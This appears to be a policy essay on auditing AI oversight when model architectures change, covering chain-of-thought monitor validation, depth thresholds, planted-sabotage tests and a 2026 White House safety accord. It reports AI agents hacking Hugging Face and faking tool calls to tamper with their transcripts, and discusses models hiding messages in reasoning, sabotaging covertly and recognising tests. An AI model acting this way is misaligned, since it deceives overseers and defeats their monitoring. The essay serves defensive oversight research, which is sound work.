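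A rule that requires re-validation for "every new model" could miss a change to a model's memory. A company could let a tested model save activations from one session to use in the next. The weights would be the same, so the company could say it wasn't a new model. Sheffield and colleagues count the longest chain of such memories towards depth. If a model with a depth of 5,000 passed its internal state through 30 sessions in a row, the total would be 150,000. They discuss exempting very slow loops, with perhaps one step a day or a week, but think it sensible to count them because a person couldn't read what the model was storing.

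In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. An ordinary transformer distilled from a latent-reasoning model would have no unusual depth or other features. Sheffield and colleagues warn that it could still pick up skills it would have been unlikely to develop under human monitoring, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They want developers to disclose when they distil from very deep models. A transfer test might also miss the problem unless it included a check for hidden codes, such as the paraphrasing test.

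Depth is least suited to agents that share internal states, because it doesn't measure the total hidden computation, which grows with every agent that joins. Redwood Research notes that sharing parts of a cache can have a similar effect with only a small increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that once a company has such models, connecting them this way may take very little work. A list of features would easily catch the change if someone had thought to include it.

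Lists, by contrast, can miss new designs because they contain only those that people already know about. A company could also describe a new technique in terms that kept it off the list. Depth is better at catching unfamiliar designs because it measures what they allow, but it can raise false alarms, as it did with the harmless balancing steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Sheffield and colleagues found that ignoring those steps shortened the longest path by only 25%, a small error compared with the effect of a design that multiplies depth by a thousand.

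Astra would have set off at least three of the four triggers. It was a new model, it reportedly had a loop, and OpenAI's monitor did worse on Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't compared Astra's depth with GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it is unknown whether depth had risen enough to set off the fourth.

Combining them is probably most sensible. Before training a frontier model, a developer would calculate its depth and check its design and training sources against a short list of features. If either raised a concern, the developer would test a prototype first. After training, the developer would run a modest transfer test on every new frontier model, and on any existing one that had gained a new kind of memory or a new way to communicate. It would fully re-validate its safety tools if the transfer test failed or the earlier checks had found a large change.

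The developer would need some confidence in the transfer test before trusting a pass, so it couldn't rely on that test alone. The depth threshold would be a guess at first, since no one has measured how much recall a monitor loses when depth doubles. Regulators could start with a cautious threshold, such as a 50% increase in depth since the last validation, and adjust it as results came in.

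## How audits can avoid tying safety to one architecture

A rule that requires re-testing can also go out of date. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires large developers to re-validate their chain-of-thought monitors after any large increase in model depth. If the leading models of 2029 reason entirely in their activations, the law will still require developers to re-test those monitors, even though the models no longer write out any reasoning to monitor.

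Method lock-in happens when a rule names a method that stops working as models change, so the rule no longer has any effect. Architecture lock-in happens when a rule keeps a method useful by discouraging the models it wouldn't work on. For example, a ban on looped transformers would help keep chain-of-thought monitoring useful. Nobody defends method lock-in, but several well-informed people want some architecture lock-in because they think the industry has no fallback as good as the chain of thought.

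### Three ways to write a safety rule

People who study regulation classify rules by what they specify. A prescriptive rule specifies the action or equipment, a performance-based rule specifies the result, and a management-based rule specifies the planning a company must do.

A prescriptive rule, such as "Run a CoT monitor on every internal use of the model", specifies exactly what the developer must do, and an inspector with little expertise can check it. But prescriptive rules tend to preserve the technology of their time. US rules locked in a headlight design by requiring separate high and low beams. This kept adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle someone, off American roads until 2022, years after European drivers could buy them. A rule about CoT monitors would be more likely to lock in a monitoring method than a model design, because it wouldn't restrict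 the model being monitored.

A commitment to "catch at least 95% of covert sabotage" is performance-based, so the developer can choose its tools and replace them when the architecture changes. Its weak point is the measurement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers helped expose this by fitting measuring equipment to cars in ordinary traffic. An AI model might recognise the test even if everyone at the company were honest.

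A management-based rule requires a company to identify its own risks, write a plan, follow it and keep records. California's SB 53 is largely management-based, as is much of the EU's Code of Practice. The approach suits a field in which companies know far more than regulators, but it can lead companies to produce excellent paperwork without making their products much safer. In 2008 an auditor working for the Peanut Corporation of America rated one of the company's plants "superior". Within about a year, investigators had linked salmonella in the company's products to nine deaths.

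Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Management-based rules encourage this. Silent invalidation is also most likely under these rules, because a company's plan covers only the assumptions that someone at the company thought of.

Rules for frontier AI probably need some of each. A performance requirement could cover the oversight itself, a management duty could require the developer to keep checking for assumptions that have failed, and a few prescriptive requirements could specify which logs to keep and who may see them. People began arguing publicly in September 2026 about whether the prescriptive requirements should include limits on architecture.

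### The argument over norms built on the chain of thought

After the leak about Astra, Korbak wrote that it would be one of the darkest days of the current AI era if a frontier lab trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale. He thought this hadn't happened yet, and he wanted the labs to commit jointly to preventing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also wanted developers to collectively rule out the most dangerous forms of training.

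The case for preserving readable reasoning jointly is that investigators, regulators and rival developers can all learn from it, while only the company that preserves it ends up with a slower or more expensive model. A company deciding for itself will therefore tend to give up too much readability. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argued that shared limits should be in everyone's interest, because nobody wants very capable models that can reliably cause severe harm unnoticed.

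A joint commitment would need to define what it rules out. If the press reports are right, Astra is itself literally recurrent, and Korbak clearly didn't mean to include it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that an industry-wide standard would take thoughtful technical specifications as well as political will. The definition could be based on opaque serial depth. An auditor could check a promise not to exceed, say, twice the depth of a named public model, although the companies would first have to agree on which points in a computation count as readable. Competition law might also be an obstacle, because rivals would be agreeing on what not to build.

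Achiam thinks it would be a mistake to build any norm on the chain of thought. He considers the effort to protect it worthwhile, but called the technique too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He objects to making legibility a principle, arguing that any strategy based on it will eventually fail and that people shouldn't take lasting reassurance from it. Monitorability declines as base models improve, and freezing architectures wouldn't stop that decline, which supports part of his argument.

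Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful method early, when nothing can replace it, just because it will eventually fail. Achiam answered that the method was unsound from the start. Shavit disagreed, citing a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far people can rely on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called chain of thought (CoT) the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He isn't very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he is worried about a gradual slide towards many loops.

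A good recent example supports Shavit and Nanda. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Those agents had tampered with their own transcripts, including by faking tool calls. Greenblatt thinks agents able to reason silently at length could have invented an elaborate false story without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning.

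An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agrees with Achiam about the chain of thought (CoT), but wants to preserve monitorability itself, whatever the method. He predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internals would be at least as good as CoT monitors. Greenblatt doubts that strong internal methods will exist so soon. He also pointed out that they could overtake CoT monitors simply because CoT monitors had lost nearly all their value. Charles Foster added that anyone who wants to rely on internal methods has to help develop them, prove that they work and scale them up.

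A temporary limit on depth that ended once a replacement had passed an agreed test would meet most of Achiam's and Shavit's objections, because Achiam's argument is strongest against a permanent norm and Shavit's against giving up the chain of thought this year. The Frontier Model Forum already advises something similar, which is to prefer architectures that need the chain of thought until interpretability offers similar insight.

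The limit's drawbacks are harder to judge because no outsider knows how much performance a frontier developer gives up by not looping its model further. A company that didn't sign could also keep any advantage that further looping provides, and a temporary limit might still encourage the complacency that Achiam fears. On balance, the limit looks worth having for the largest models, mainly because a company that has built several generations on a deep architecture will find it very hard to go back. But it would only slow the decline, so developers would have to use the time to work on replacements.

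### Requirements stated as properties

Auditors can reduce both kinds of lock-in by wording their requirements carefully. The table applies four possible requirements, starting with the one most closely tied to a method, to three models: a looped transformer that runs all its layers four times, a text diffusion model like DiffusionGemma, and a latent-reasoning model that feeds its internal state back for 1,000 steps and then writes only an answer.

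| Requirement | Looped transformer | Text diffusion model | Latent-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a CoT monitor | Passes, even if the monitor misses more than before | Passes, even if the monitor never sees the earlier drafts | Passes, with almost nothing to read |
| Keep the model's written reasoning readable | Passes, although it may write less of its reasoning | Arguable, because a reader can follow the drafts but not always the reasons for the changes | Passes on a literal reading, because it writes no reasoning |
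| Keep depth within twice that of the last validated model | Fails, unless the loops replace ordinary layers | Passes or fails depending on whether the vectors between steps count as readable | Fails |
| Catch at least 95% of planted sabotage, with false alarms below 1% | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |

The second requirement is still tied to the chain of thought, though it sounds like a property of the model, and a model can satisfy it by writing nothing. The third is useful as a temporary limit, or as a reason to look more closely. Only the fourth treats all the designs alike. A latent-reasoning model could pass if its developer had good enough probes, and an ordinary transformer could fail if its monitor was poor.

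Even a 1% limit on false alarms may be too high. If a company's agents complete 100,000 harmless tasks a day, that limit allows 1,000 daily false alarms, and people would soon stop reading them carefully. The requirement should also apply to the whole system, including the software that ranks alerts and the staff who respond to them. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra sometimes caught sabotage but ranked it too low to page anyone.

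A performance requirement such as "catch at least 95% of planted sabotage" shifts the difficulty to designing the test, because how meaningful the result is depends on what sabotage the testers plant.

### Accepted methods and equivalent ones

A small developer may not want to design its own proof that its oversight works. A law could state the required property, while a technical body kept a separate list of methods it accepts as evidence. The body could then change the list without waiting for the legislature. Each entry should specify which model designs it covers, because an unqualified entry for "chain-of-thought monitoring" would lock developers into one method again. A better entry would accept chain-of-thought monitoring only for models no deeper than those on which someone had recently tested it.

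A list of accepted methods can also lock in an architecture by accident. If it contains only methods for transformers, a developer with a different design has no accepted way to show its model is safe. An equivalence clause lets the developer use any method it can show is at least as good as an accepted one.

The drafters would have to specify the baseline for "as good". Suppose a CoT monitor caught 95% of planted sabotage on an ordinary transformer but catches only 70% on its looped successor. The developer then builds a probe that catches 75%. If the clause compares the two tools on the new model, the probe counts as an improvement, although oversight has become much worse. Greenblatt described this situation, in which internal methods outperform CoT monitoring because the chain of thought has lost its value. The clause should compare the probe with the 95% that people relied on when they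 accepted the earlier model.

Small allowances can also add up. If each replacement may be three percentage points worse than the tool it replaces, five replacements could lower the catch rate from 95% to 80%. Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for the same problem in drugs, where each new drug is almost as good as the last but the series gets worse over time. Comparing every replacement with the original reference point prevents this.

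An equivalence clause with a fixed reference point would in practice keep latent-reasoning models out of high-stakes use for now, because nobody has shown that probes can match a CoT monitor on a strong transformer. Once somebody did, the restriction would end without anyone having to repeal a ban. The clause is therefore a better way to impose the temporary limit than a list of forbidden designs, although it would apply only after the developer had paid to train the model.

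### Expiry dates

An audit certificate without an end date encourages people to keep relying on old results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a new service for AI agents that combines an ordinary examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in more auditing, but quarterly testing would clearly improve on a single test.

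Three months is still a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol only 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and the two models differed greatly in how well they could control their chains of thought. A certificate should therefore cover a particular model at particular settings, and expire on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse when a key assumption fails, which would add protection before the expiry date if somebody notices the failure.

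If a developer can carry on as before after its certificate expires, while it waits for a new audit, the expiry date is only a reminder. A stricter arrangement would withdraw whatever the certificate had justified. For instance, a developer that let its agents work without human approval because a monitor was watching them would have to bring back human approval until the monitor passed a new audit.

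Expiry dates suit limits on architecture too. A cap on depth could end after a year unless the companies or the regulator renewed it, which would force them to look at the evidence again. But they might let the cap lapse because they were busy or under pressure, even if the evidence hadn't improved. Requiring them to publish their reasons for renewing the cap or letting it lapse would help a little.

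### Planted behaviours

To test a monitor, an auditor needs cases where the right answer is already known. The auditor can instruct or train a copy of the model to do something specific, mix those runs with ordinary ones, and give them all to the developer's monitoring team without saying which are which. The team reports what it finds.

In covert tests that became public in 2015, US investigators got mock explosives and banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A reviewer who checked only that the scanners were on and the staff were at their posts would have missed these failures.

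In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four other teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed. An auditor with only an ordinary customer's access may fail for the same reason, and a latent-reasoning model would make the audit harder because the auditor would have less of its reasoning to read.

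The number of planted cases sets how much an auditor can honestly claim. If a monitor really catches a share p of cases, the chance that it catches n independent cases in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

If the monitor catches all of 59 planted cases, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of cases like these. If it misses one, the auditor needs 93 cases in total to make the same claim. To claim a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the auditor needs 299 cases without a miss. A large developer can manage this many cases, but the test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches real misbehaviour that doesn't resemble them.

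Different architectures need different planted cases. With the looped transformer, the auditor can run the same scenarios at two, three and four loops. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote a digit, used it, and then overwrote it, so an auditor of a diffusion model should plant behaviour whose only evidence disappears before the final draft. If the monitoring team sees only finished text, it will miss those cases, and the audit will have revealed a gap in the monitoring.

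### Confidential access to the architecture

Auditors need to know roughly what kind of model they are testing to choose suitable cases, but they don't need the full design. One page could cover most of what matters: how deep the model is compared with the last one validated, what information passes between its steps, sessions or agents in a form people can't read, and which settings could increase its depth after release. The last item covers Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI might have a "dial" for Astra's depth.

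The policy writer Dean Ball used the panic over Astra to argue for this kind of access. He compared the panic to arguing on social media about every listed company's finances instead of reading audited accounts. He wants independent experts to scrutinise developers' architectural decisions and to be free to tell the government and the public what they think.

Financial auditors see confidential accounts and publish only an opinion. An AI auditor could likewise state that it had reviewed all the changes to a model's architecture and repeated the tests those changes affected, without disclosing that the model was looped. But accountants have shared rules for what counts as profit, while two AI auditors who learned that a model loops four times might disagree about whether the looping mattered.

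The table applies these devices to the three test cases.

| Device | Looped transformer | Text diffusion model | Latent-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of accepted methods | Covers CoT monitoring up to a tested number of loops | Has to say which drafts the monitor reads | Has nothing to offer yet |
| Equivalence clause | Compares oversight with that of the last unlooped model | Compares it with that of an ordinary sibling, ignoring tests to which either model doesn't react | Is the only route to approval |
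| Expiry date | Ends the certificate if the developer adds loops | Ends it if the blocks get longer or the steps more numerous | Has to be short, because further training could change what the vectors mean |
| Planted behaviours | Can use the old scenarios | Need evidence that vanishes between drafts | Test probes and action monitors, since there is little text |
| Confidential access | Shows how many loops run, and how many could | Shows what the vectors between steps carry | Shows how long the hidden state lasts and which agents share it |

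The looped transformer is the easiest of the three to audit, because the old tools still run on it and the old scenarios still make sense. For the same reason, an audit that only checks whether the tools run is more likely to miss a problem in it than in the other two.

### Cotra's objection

All of this assumes that auditors have a settled standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't have one for loss of control. Cotra thinks outside groups can be valuable in checking safety cases and commitments, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

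She argues that most of the companies' own claims are too general for anyone to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. Even forecasts a few months ahead are unreliable, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

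Cotra concludes that the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it. Outside investigators would form hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do, and would publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety practices that worked, scientists with no stake in any AI company could join the discussion, and everyone could judge whether an investigator had done a good job. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack came fairly close to this standard. It included an appendix on methods, but not the investigators' prompts or code.

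Cotra is right about broad claims, because an auditor who certified that a model posed an acceptable risk of loss of control would be presenting an opinion as an official finding. Writing today's measures into law could also make things worse through another form of method lock-in, since developers would keep aiming at those measures long after researchers had found better ones.

The objection is weaker against narrow claims. An auditor can test whether a monitor catches the same planted sabotage on a looped model as on its predecessor without knowing the overall risk from either model. A drop in the detection rate would be informative even if the scenarios were imperfect, though an unchanged rate would be less so, for the reasons Cotra gives. Audits of safety tools can therefore start before the wider science is settled, as long as the auditor certifies only the comparison, not the model's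 safety.

Cotra's preference for open evidence conflicts with confidential access. An investigator could publish the scenarios after use and the catch rates on both models, while withholding the number of loops. Outside scientists could then check whether oversight had worsened, but would struggle to work out why. They are in roughly this position with Astra. Companies that want to keep architectures secret should at least let a few independent researchers see enough to study the cause.

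### Who would do the auditing

The main US plan for outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later reports.

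The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
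3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the other three layers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, and that "morally binding" was Trump's phrase.

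The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
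| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor had tested anything.

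Neither Mascellino's description of the four layers nor the list of deadlines mentions a change of architecture. The accord may still cover one, depending on how auditors interpret their task. Auditors of company controls normally ask whether a control suits its purpose and whether it ran as designed. After a developer loops its model, a CoT monitor would still run as designed but might no longer suit its purpose. An auditor who took "working" to mean "running" would approve the monitor, but one who took it to mean "catching what it is there to catch" would have to test it on the new model.

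The companies could use the minimum standards due by 31 January to remove the ambiguity. It would be enough to say that if a model becomes much deeper or gains a new way to store or share information that people can't read, earlier evidence about a monitor doesn't count until the auditor has seen the tests repeated. But these are internal standards, so each company will decide whether to include such a rule.

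The choice of auditor matters as much as the wording. Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a monitor and then assess it, or agree to a scope so narrow that the report leaves out the main risks. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they didn't examine. She also thinks audits need both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking controls. An accountant might never ask whether a model was looped, while a machine-learning researcher might overlook that nobody at the company was reading the alerts.

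A separate industry body may eventually set the tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a September CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. He wanted testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

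Rubio-Licht's account of the plan doesn't mention changes of architecture either, but such a body would be well suited to keep a list of accepted methods. It could update the list quickly, and its members would know which designs were coming. But they would also have an interest in a list that suited their own models, which is the problem Cofone describes. If the body tested models only before deployment, it would also miss a looped model that a company used only for its own research.

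Other proposals differ in how much an evaluator would learn about a model's design. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies, so they could learn about a new architecture while the company was still planning it. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise, but companies would be least willing to explain their architectures to them, so rivals' tests would have to work without that information.

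Even a good audit needs someone who can act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected people about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Under the accord, an auditor who found that a monitor no longer worked on a new architecture would report it to a committee of the company's own board, and the company would decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.
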